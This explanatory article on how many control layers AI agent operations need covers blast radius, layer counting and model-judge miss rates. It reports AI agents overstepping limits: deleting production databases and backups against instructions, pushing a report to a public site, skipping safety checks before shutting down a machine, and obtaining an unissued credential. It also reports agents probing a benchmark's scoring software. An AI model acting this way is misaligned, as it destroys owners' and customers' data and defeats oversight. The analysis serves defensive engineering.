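# How many control layers high-consequence AI operations need, and what the layers cost

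## AI agents and the controls placed around their actions

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on other systems through tools, often over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. By itself it can only produce text, so other software connects its output to tools such as a command line, a database, an email account or a cloud provider's control panel. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer support tickets and keep servers running. Some of that work involves data a business cannot do without, so engineers have built controls that limit what an agent can do, catch a bad action before it takes effect, or repair the damage afterwards.

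Definitions of an agent differ slightly in emphasis. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), stresses persistent objectives, planning over several steps and the power to affect external systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's parts as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. Under either definition, tools make mistakes more serious because an agent can change a live system directly and then build on that change in its next steps, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect on such a system until a person acts on it.

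### How one tool call can delete a database

A tool call is a request by an agent to use one of its tools. The software around the model supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details a request must contain. When the model produces text in the right form, such as the name of a deletion tool and the identifier of a storage volume, the software passes the request to the program that carries it out. The result comes back to the model as text, the model produces its next request, and so on until the task ends. Nothing in this mechanism marks a call as high-consequence. Requests to list a folder and to erase a database are both a line or two of text, often with the same credential attached.

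In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the chief executive's account, reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used for tests, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

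Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, in effect a password for programs, on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately after a single request, although the company's dashboard for human users delayed the same kind of deletion for 48 hours in case they changed their minds. The backups were deleted too because they were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The deletion took nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that once Railway's staff stepped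 in, they restored the data in about an hour from a separate set of disaster backups.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes while clearing out a test folder. The folder held 614 pointers to the real files, and the cleanup followed them. The developer apparently had no remote copy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to put it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it. Most of these accounts come from the people or firms involved, one of them through a Reddit thread, so they establish that such incidents happen but not how often.

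Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a harmful action. The agent may be overeager and delete something that is in the way of its task. It may mistake one resource for another, such as a shared database for a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. These causes call for different remedies in the long run, but a control that blocks the harmful action works against all four without having to identify the cause.

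### An operations agent with three tools

As a simple example, an operations agent that looks after a company's booking service at night might have three tools, which let it read the service's logs, restart the service, and delete the production database. Reading the logs changes nothing. Restarting the service makes customers wait about a minute. Deleting the database may put the company out of business unless somebody can restore the data.

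Companies often give an agent the third tool's power by accident, because deleting old databases is ordinary operations work and the credential for the old databases also opens the live one. Abdelwahab describes a similar Railway product, an assistant that manages services, diagnoses failing deployments and proposes code fixes, but holds every destructive step for the user's review.

Suppose the booking service stops at three in the morning because a disk is full. The agent reads the logs and finds the cause. It can restart the service, which may not help, or free some space. Deleting the database, the largest thing on the disk, would free the most space but also erase the data in it.

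### The main kinds of control

The simplest control is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Railway, for instance, issues tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a customer can limit a project token to a single environment. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the PocketOS production volume. Under least privilege, the operations agent would get a credential that lets it read logs and restart the service, and only a person could delete databases.

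Containment uses controls outside the model, such as an isolated machine or a closed network, to limit what an agent can reach. These limits apply regardless of what the model outputs. Containment takes upkeep because each new capability needs its own configuration, and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation, as Anthropic acknowledges of the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code. An operations agent cannot run entirely in a sandbox because its job is to act on the live service, but its owner can still block its access to the open internet.

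Some controls are gates, which decide whether to allow an action before it runs. A rule layer is a gate that applies fixed, written rules without using an AI model. Claude Code, for example, has a rule list that allows file reads and text searches. The strictest version, default-deny, refuses every call that no rule expressly allows. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training body, regard default-deny as the most critical pattern for securing agents. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they cover only what their writer foresaw. A rule against deleting any database labelled "production" does not protect a live database that nobody labelled.

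A model judge is a gate in which a language model reads the proposed action and gives a verdict. It can use context that a rule cannot express. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. A model judge can take into account that the request was vague, that the deletion was irreversible and that the user may have meant only the local copies. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a model judge handles most approvals in place of the user, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, because a plausible excuse might sway it.

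Human approval makes the action wait until a person agrees to it. In their joint guidance, the six agencies ask for it where mistakes would have serious consequences, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. (Network egress is traffic leaving the organisation's own network.) Under that wording, even the operations agent's restart might need approval. The weakness of this control is that it depends on people's attention. By Anthropic's first count, Claude Code users accepted 93% of the requests it put to them, presumably without reading them all.

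Monitoring happens during and after an agent's actions. Software records each prompt, tool call and response, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks wrong. Some systems add a circuit breaker, which suspends the agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. A circuit breaker acts too late to prevent a deletion that takes a single call. It is more useful against a long series of small harmful actions, which it can stop early.

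The last control layer is recovery through backups, undo functions, and rollback to an earlier state. Recovery can greatly reduce the damage from a harmful action but can't prevent it, and backups don't help once an agent has published a secret. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a Chicago law professor recovered a year of lecture notes from Dropbox after an agent deleted them while updating page numbers. Where the copies are stored matters a great deal. PocketOS lost the backups that shared a volume with its live data, but the ones that Railway kept elsewhere survived. Railway has since added to its programming interface the 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had.

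Written instructions to the model are not on this list because they work only as long as the model follows them. A control layer here means a safeguard that can by itself stop or limit a given harm, even when the other safeguards have failed. Instructions probably make bad actions rarer, but the PocketOS agent had been instructed not to issue destructive commands that nobody had asked for, and it issued one anyway.

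### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a gate works. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose the operations agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless. A gate blocks 18 of the harmful actions and 49 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2 out of 20 harmful actions, or 10%, and its false alarm rate is 49 out of 980 harmless actions, or 5%. Despite the low false alarm rate, engineers who investigate the 67 blocked actions will find that 49 of them, nearly three in four, were harmless.

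Lowering either the miss rate or the false alarm rate usually raises the other, as Anthropic's published figures for auto mode show. Auto mode's model judge works in two stages. The first is fast and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It missed 6.6% of a set of harmful actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged and can release it. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The harmful set contained only 52 actions, so each action changes the miss rate by about two percentage points.

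A gate's miss rate also depends partly on which harmful actions it is tested on, so any single rate quoted for a model judge reflects a choice of test. The same two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. In a later test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, auto mode let through 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands.

### Defence in depth

None of these figures is low enough when an agent could delete a production database. Computer security usually deals with such risks through defence in depth, which means using several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is disastrous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for agents in the same terms.

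The argument for layering controls is that miss rates multiply, so several mediocre safeguards seem to add up to an excellent one. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, the first lets through 100 of every 1,000. If the second misses 10% of those 100, then 10 get past both, and the joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every layer lets through, is 1%. A third layer of the same quality would bring it down to 0.1%.

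The weak step is the second one. The 100 actions that reach the second layer are no random sample. They are the ones that the first layer found hard, and the second may well find them hard too. Written out, the calculation is

joint miss rate = (first layer's miss rate) × (second layer's miss rate on what the first has missed).

Multiplying two layers' ordinary miss rates gives their joint miss rate only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Suppose the first layer has a 10% miss rate. If the second layer misses half of what gets past the first, the joint miss rate is 5%. If it misses all of it, the joint miss rate stays at 10% and the second layer adds nothing. Only measuring the joint miss rate can show how much protection the second layer adds in a given pair.

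A common cause is a single fault or weakness that defeats several layers at once. PocketOS had one because its data and first line of backups were on the same volume, and one call removed both. Two model judges built on the same language model could similarly share a blind spot, and adding more such judges would not remove it.

Multiplying miss rates also requires that each layer can block an action on its own. The two stages of auto mode's judge do not meet this condition because the second can overrule the first, which is why the miss rate rose when Anthropic added the second stage. Anthropic does claim that the judge and auto mode's separate screen for planted instructions "compound", because the judge never sees the material that the screen examines. This is a sensible reason to expect some independence, but it is an argument from design, and the figures Anthropic published alongside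 it do not include a joint miss rate for the pair.

For the operations agent, much depends on that "if". Its owner has to decide how much control each of the three tools needs, given the damage each could do. The joint guidance ranks controls by stakes, with approval by several agents for moderate stakes and a human's approval on top for high stakes, but it does not specify how many layers the delete call needs. The owner then has to find out whether those layers fail independently or only look separate on a diagram. Every layer also adds delay, expense and complexity and blocks some harmless work, so the owner has to decide how much of this is acceptable for a service that must be running again by morning.

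## Blast radius: how much damage an operation could do

An operation is one action, or a bounded series of actions, that an agent carries out on a real system. Its blast radius is the most damage it could do, given what its environment permits, before something stops it. In the booking service, reading the logs could do almost no damage, provided they contain no passwords, while deleting the database could destroy every booking the company holds.

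The last part of the definition could make it circular, because the owner uses the blast radius to decide how many safeguards an operation needs, but those safeguards may themselves stop the operation. The owner can avoid this by assuming that every gate has failed. A gate makes a harmful action less likely to run but does not limit the damage once the action is running. Narrow permissions, a spending cap or a circuit breaker still limit the damage at that point, so the owner can take them into account if somebody has checked that they work.

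### From explosives to AI agents

A bomb's blast radius is the distance within which its explosion does harm. Cloud engineers borrowed the term for the part of a system that a single failure or security breach can affect. Slides from a 2024 conference of the computing association USENIX define it separately for each service, by the tenants (the customers who share the system), the resources, or both. The Amazon Web Services guide *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares the idea to a ship's bulkheads, which divide the hull into watertight compartments so that a breach floods only one.

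The term needs some adjustment for agents. Cloud engineers mostly worry about components breaking, but in the PocketOS case every component worked as designed. Abdelwahab argues that agents have little sense of blast radius, whereas a person knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the programming interface treats them alike. He also argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The first point seems right, but the second overstates how reliably people stop, as Knight Capital's engineers showed in 2012 (below).

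### Damage, likelihood and capability

Blast radius leaves out how likely the damage is, whereas risk, in the usual engineering sense, is likelihood times damage. Suppose an unnecessary restart costs the booking service $20, and one restart in ten is unnecessary. The expected loss is $2 per restart. If losing the database would cost $2 million, and the agent wrongly deletes it once in a million tasks, the expected loss is $2 per task. The company can afford an unnecessary restart every night for years but may not survive one deletion, so it has reason to control the two operations differently even though the risk is the same.

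Likelihood is also hard to measure when the harmful event is rare. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain computing infrastructure, reviewed 16,511 commands that agents issued during trials and flagged 27 (0.16%) as risky. Of these, 22 were attempts to probe the benchmark's scoring software and three were destructive file operations, including the deletion of live database files that the agent was supposed to be repairing. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate. The reviewers also kept no full record of the commands they cleared, so the true number may be higher. An owner can estimate the blast radius without such data by listing what the agent's credentials and network connections allow it to do.

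Using a more capable model limits the damage less than one might expect. Drawing on a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, Microsoft argues that better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain can do as much damage as before. PocketOS was using what its founder considered the best model on sale, but a much weaker model with the same token could have sent the same one-line request.

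Capability does matter in one respect. A more capable agent is more likely to find a permission its owner overlooked, so the damage it does in practice may come closer to the worst case. That is a good reason to define blast radius by what the environment permits, since an estimate based on what the current model could probably do could be out of date as soon as the company switches models.

### Reach and severity

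An operation's reach is the number of systems, records or people it can affect. Anthropic reports that one of its internal agents tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a cluster of machines). The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

The damage can extend well beyond the company that runs the agent. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes the Saturday morning after the deletion, when people arrived at car rental offices that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

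Severity is how bad the damage is for those it affects. Anthropic has published a scale for this, which it used to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It runs from 0 to 10 and has three anchor points:

| Score | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Production-level harm | Deleting rows from a production database |
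| 10 | Company-wide, irreversible harm | Leaking a company's entire source code |

A model did the grading and also scored how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Both percentages refer to sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so neither measures how common such actions are in ordinary use.

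The scale is useful for ranking actions, but it combines severity, reach and reversibility in one number. Two actions that both score 7 may need quite different controls if the owner can undo one in a minute and can't undo the other.

Average scores are even less informative about the worst case. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to score the risk of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Most bug fixes are harmless, which keeps the average low, but the blast radius of a deployment depends on the worst fix the agent could deploy.

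### Reversibility

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A disclosure is never reversible under the third condition, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it.

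Under the second condition, backups that the same credential can delete do not make a deletion reversible, because the deletion can remove them too, as it did at PocketOS. Crane calls such a backup "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, he restored a three-month-old backup. The eventual recovery depended on copies that PocketOS did not control and apparently did not know about. An owner should count a provider's copies when estimating blast radius only if the provider has promised to restore them within a stated time.

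Even a successful restoration can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original contents but erased whatever a colleague had written since. In a small database, removing a table the agent had created returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also removed a row someone else had added to the table. An action that is easy to undo after one minute may therefore be hard to undo after a day, when other people's work depends on the changed state.

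*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for damage by agents in business software, includes a less obvious kind of irreversibility. In one of its tasks, the agent must get approval from a Change Advisory Board, a committee that reviews changes to live systems, before making a change. An agent that skips this step can easily reset the database field afterwards, but it will still have made an unauthorised change. How much this adds to the blast radius depends on the organisation. A bank that has to account to a regulator for every change would probably care more than the booking service.

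*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* gives the best available estimate of how many agent actions are irreversible. In it, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The calls were a random sample from customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Claude classified the calls but could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It also considered each call separately, so it would have missed irreversible damage that several calls did together.

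Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by reversibility and put 115 of them, or 21%, in the least reversible class. This share is far higher than Anthropic's 0.8%, but the two figures are compatible because agents spend most of their calls on reading and editing. A tool still adds to an agent's blast radius even if the agent rarely calls it. The 21% is a rough figure. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the classifications with an AI model's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original ones, and in 67 of the others he judged the tool to be less reversible. Some of the disagreement arose from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see the result.

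### Speed and time to detection

Some operations do damage continuously until someone stops them. For these,

damage before stop = damage per minute × minutes until someone notices and halts it.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a failure that involved ordinary software rather than AI. Knight, an American stockbroker, used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges. In July 2012 it installed new code on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders to that server activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the code that stopped this function when an order was complete, so the server kept trading.

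SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million. Dividing by 45 gives the damage per minute:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute.

At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, and a halt after one minute to about $10 million.

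Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts, but staff seem to have spent much of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. In one attempt at a fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

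An automatic halt could have been much faster. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's unwanted positions, long and short combined, came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $148 million a minute. If they had all passed through that account at a steady rate, they would have exceeded the limit in less than a second.

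The formula is only approximate, and the estimates for an earlier halt are rough, because damage rarely accumulates at a constant rate. Knight's rate must have changed when the fault spread to the other servers. Its trades also affected prices, which moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

An operation can't destroy more than it can reach. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds to destroy everything it could reach. For an operation this fast, quicker detection can only shorten the outage that follows, so the owner has to prevent the deletion or be able to recover from it.

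At the other extreme, damage can be slow and go unnoticed for a long time. Microsoft reports that Azure SRE Agent found a password or key in a customer's code during an investigation, quoted it in its findings, and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. Nothing broke, so nothing set off an alarm, but anyone who could read the findings or the memory could now read the secret. The damage per minute was tiny, but the secret could have stayed exposed for a very long time, because companies that replace their secrets regularly don't usually look for copies in an agent's notes.

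### When the same command does different damage

The blast radius depends on the target as well as the command. Shutting down a disposable test machine is routine, but shutting down one that a company's other systems depend on may be a disaster. Microsoft concludes that approval should depend on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Only the first two affect the blast radius, because the evidence affects how likely the action is to be a mistake.

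An operation's intended target doesn't limit the damage if the agent can act on the wrong system. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate, but the deletion was not limited to staging, and the token allowed it. If one credential gives access to both the test and live systems, the owner should assume that any deletion made with it could affect the live system.

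The destination matters in the same way for actions that send data. Pushing code to a team's private repository is ordinary work for an agent, but pushing the same code to a public repository may leak it, and by Waghmare and Sufi's third condition nobody can undo a leak. Anthropic says auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it allows a push.

### When harmless steps add up

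In February 2026 an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent had advised him to keep that site separate from the course platform, but he put it into the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

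Both sites relied on Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a state file, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it, then told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed deleting the duplicates through Terraform, since Terraform had created them, and Grigorev agreed because this sounded sensible. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so Terraform deleted it.

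The deletion removed two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with all the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traces the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups whose restoration he had never fully tested.

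Copying a state file and deleting duplicates are both normal, and a check that looked at either step alone might well have approved it. The final command was clearly destructive, but it was catastrophic only because of the file the agent had unpacked earlier. This is why the definition of an operation includes a bounded series of actions. The owner has to estimate the blast radius of the whole series, including how early steps change what later steps can reach.

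Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and identified 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. A simple rule based on whether each call read or wrote data would have paused that action in 18 of the runs. A check that also tracked what the agent had read earlier in the session would have paused it in all 29. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web page fetch as a way for data to leave, so the result supports looking at the whole session but doesn't show how much this would help elsewhere.

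### What the environment permits and what the owner intended

People tend to estimate blast radius from what they meant the agent to do, which can be very misleading. Crane created the PocketOS token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes. He would presumably have estimated its blast radius as a few misdirected web addresses, and he writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could delete.

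Microsoft describes a similar gap in Azure SRE Agent. During a test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Its instructions prohibited this, but the network allowed it. The image was only test data, but the agent could have sent a customer's screenshot the same way.

In another incident, the agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing the hardware they run on, but only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped and called for a person. Instead, it matched the situation to a past case in which deallocation had been safe, and shut the machine down. The five checks existed only as instructions, and the agent could shut down a machine without completing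 them, so the blast radius included every machine it had authority to shut down. Microsoft does not report what the machine was for or the consequences of the shutdown. It has since moved more of its controls outside the agent's reach.

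## What counts as one control layer

The owner of the booking service could list four things that protect its database. The agent has instructions not to delete live data, a model judge reads each command before it runs, a log records everything the agent does, and a backup sits in a separate account. How many control layers these provide depends on what each can do alone and on which harm the owner is considering.

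### The test from chemical plants

Chemical engineers count safeguards using layer of protection analysis, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) set out in a 2001 book. An engineer estimates how often something starts to go wrong, such as a tank overfilling, and then gives each qualifying safeguard credit for making an accident less likely. AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines a qualifying safeguard as one that can stop the sequence of events regardless of what started it or what the other layers do.

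The most detailed first-hand guidance comes from Britain. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, and the vapour exploded. The fire burned for several days and destroyed most of the site, according to a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, titled *Buncefield response*. Afterwards the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* required every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. *IPL/CMS*, a conference paper on maintaining such layers, lists specificity, independence and dependability. Together, the two overlapping lists give four conditions.

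Specificity means that the layer can prevent the particular harm by itself. The Process Safety Leadership Group breaks this down into detecting the danger, deciding what to do, and acting in time. A high-level alarm on a tank only detects the danger. It becomes a layer when the owner adds someone to respond and a separate valve or pump switch for that person to use. Until then, it is at most an improvement to another layer. A cloud provider's permission check does all three, because it compares each request with the credential and refuses any that the credential does not cover.

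A layer must be independent of both the other layers and the cause of the trouble. Two alarms that read the same gauge count as one layer, and neither counts if the gauge's failure let the tank overfill. In the simplest version of the method, a person whose mistake started the trouble also gets no credit for noticing it later. By that standard, Grigorev's agreement to the deletion at DataTalks.Club was not a layer, because the trouble began with a file he had left on his old computer.

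The Petro Solutions, an industry website, says a layer must be dependable enough to cut risk at least tenfold, which corresponds to a miss rate of 10% or less. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows at most a tenfold reduction to be claimed for automatic protection that doesn't meet the relevant engineering standard. An ordinary layer therefore counts as about a tenfold reduction, and anyone who claims more has to show that the equipment and its upkeep justify it.

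A layer is auditable if somebody can check that it still works. The owner should know how it could degrade, what would reveal this, and how often to look. A backup that nobody has tried to restore fails this condition, even if it later turns out to work. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* observes that companies frequently ignore auditability until someone has to do the audit, if that ever happens.

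AIChE lists seven attributes, and two of them matter more for software than one might expect. Access security means controlling who can alter the layer, and management of change means reviewing the layer again when something around it changes. Microsoft found that an outside server supplying tools to its agent could expand what it offered after the initial review, and that nothing in the connection protocol would reveal the change. A layer can therefore stop passing the test even if no one at the company has altered it.

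### Preventing, checking, limiting and restoring

Layers also differ in when they act. *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers*, from AIChE's process safety centre (CCPS), separates measures that remove a hazard, measures that stop a chain of events before the accident, and measures that reduce the impact afterwards. For an AI agent, least privilege and containment prevent harm, gates check proposed actions, spending caps and circuit breakers limit the damage, and backups restore what was lost.

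What a layer does determines which harms it counts against. Fuel depots surround their tanks with a wall called a bund, which catches spilled fuel. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives a bund no credit against an explosion, because it doesn't stop a vapour cloud from forming, but it can count against groundwater pollution. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says more generally that the same safeguard may qualify for one hazard scenario but not another.

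A backup of the booking database works the same way. It counts as a layer against permanent loss of the data, but never against a leak of customers' details. It counts against a Saturday morning without bookings only if somebody can restore it before customers arrive. The owner therefore has to name the harm before counting layers, and "something happens to the database" is too vague because it covers all three.

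### Counting by route

Harm can usually occur through more than one route, and each route may have different control layers. For instance, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions covered its dashboard but not the programming interface that the PocketOS agent used. An inspector who counted safeguards across Railway's whole system would have included the delay, even though it did not apply to the agent's route.

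The useful number is therefore the lowest one:

depth against a harm = fewest layers on any route to that harm.

Suppose the operations agent could permanently destroy the booking data in three ways. If it uses its delete tool, there are two layers, because a person has to approve the call and the separate backup survives. If it runs a command on the database server, there are also two, because a model judge checks the command and the backup again survives. If it deletes the underlying storage through the cloud provider's interface, the backup is the only layer. The depth is the lowest of these counts, which is one. A second approver on the delete tool would not change the depth, but a single gate on the storage interface would raise it to two.

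Taking the minimum makes sense even if the agent rarely uses the weakest route, because blocking one route makes the agent more likely to use the others. Microsoft points out that an agent can change its plan between any two tool calls and can reach the same effect through three different tools. The company recently closed a gap that had left an action blocked in one tool but available through another channel.

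No owner can be sure of having listed every route, so it makes sense to put layers where the routes meet. If the database itself blocks deletion, it doesn't matter which tool sent the request. Railway's eventual fix, a delay in the programming interface as well as the dashboard, was a step toward this. Microsoft likewise recommends placing gates as close as possible to each effect on the live system.

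### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's agent for cloud faults is a good test of this counting method because the company describes four boundaries in some detail, and each is a serious piece of engineering.

The first is an isolated machine. The agent's reasoning runs in a trusted environment, but the code it writes runs in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, where the agent can install software and start programs freely. The policies, the company's secrets and the software that enforces the rules stay outside the virtual machine, and the network blocks connections to any destination that Microsoft hasn't allowed. During a test of an earlier design that kept everything on one machine, the agent obtained a new credential for itself without going through the system that was supposed to issue credentials.

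The second boundary lets the agent use credentials without holding them. When a tool needs to log in, it receives a single-use stand-in that has no value by itself. As the request leaves the virtual machine, a proxy checks that it matches the tool call, destination and operation that the stand-in covers, then swaps the stand-in for a real, short-lived credential.

The third is approval. In production, reads need no approval, writes need a person's approval, and the system blocks deletes outright. Microsoft finds this rule safe but crude because it treats every change alike.

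The fourth boundary limits the agent to the authority of the person asking. Several people share each agent, and without this limit a junior user could use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Someone with the lowest role can observe the agent but not direct it, while administrators can approve or delegate the most powerful actions. Before the agent starts to reason, the user's role determines which tools, systems and credentials are available to it.

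Suppose the agent decides to shut down a virtual machine that it has permission to shut down but should leave running. The isolated machine lets the request out because the agent's job is to manage Azure. The proxy supplies the credential because the call, destination and operation all match. The fourth boundary also allows the request, because the person who asked has the authority to shut machines down. Only approval can stop the mistake, and only if the approver notices it.

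The table applies the same reasoning to other harms. Microsoft publishes no such count, but its description supports these answers.

| Harm | Isolated machine | Credential proxy | Approval | Caller's authority | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken shutdown, requested by someone entitled to order it | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| The same shutdown, requested by someone who is not | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
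| Customer's screenshot sent to an unknown website | Yes | No | Unclear | No | At least 1 |
| Agent keeps a login credential for later use | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Agent quotes a password found in a customer's code | No | No | No | No | 0 |

A system with four boundaries thus has one or two layers against most of these harms and none against the last. A password in a customer's code reaches the agent through an ordinary read, which none of the boundaries blocks. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets from tool output before the model sees them, which would be the first layer against that harm.

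Even the two layers against a request the user isn't entitled to make are not fully independent, because a person's role also affects which actions need approval. If somebody mistakenly gives a junior user an administrator's role, that one error could remove both layers.

The table also assumes that each boundary covers the route the operation takes. In the virtual machine incident described earlier, the shutdown took a route that the approval policy did not cover, so that route had no control layers.

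### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent has five parts that an owner might count as control layers: an allowlist, an exemption for edits inside the project, a screen on incoming content, a two-stage model judge, and a rule that brings a person back after repeated blocks.

The allowlist covers file reads and text searches, and users can add narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. When a user switches to auto mode, the software suspends broader rules that would let the agent run any code, though Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete. Under default-deny, an allowlist is a layer because the gate refuses anything not on it. In auto mode, anything not on the allowlist goes to the judge, so the allowlist itself blocks nothing. A dangerous command added to it by mistake skips the judge and so passes through one layer fewer.

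Edits to files inside the project also skip the judge. Anthropic allows this because people can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Version control is therefore the control layer here, and it lets people restore what an edit changed. This works well for ordinary source code, but if a file in the project folder isn't under version control, the judge doesn't check edits to it and there is no stored version to restore.

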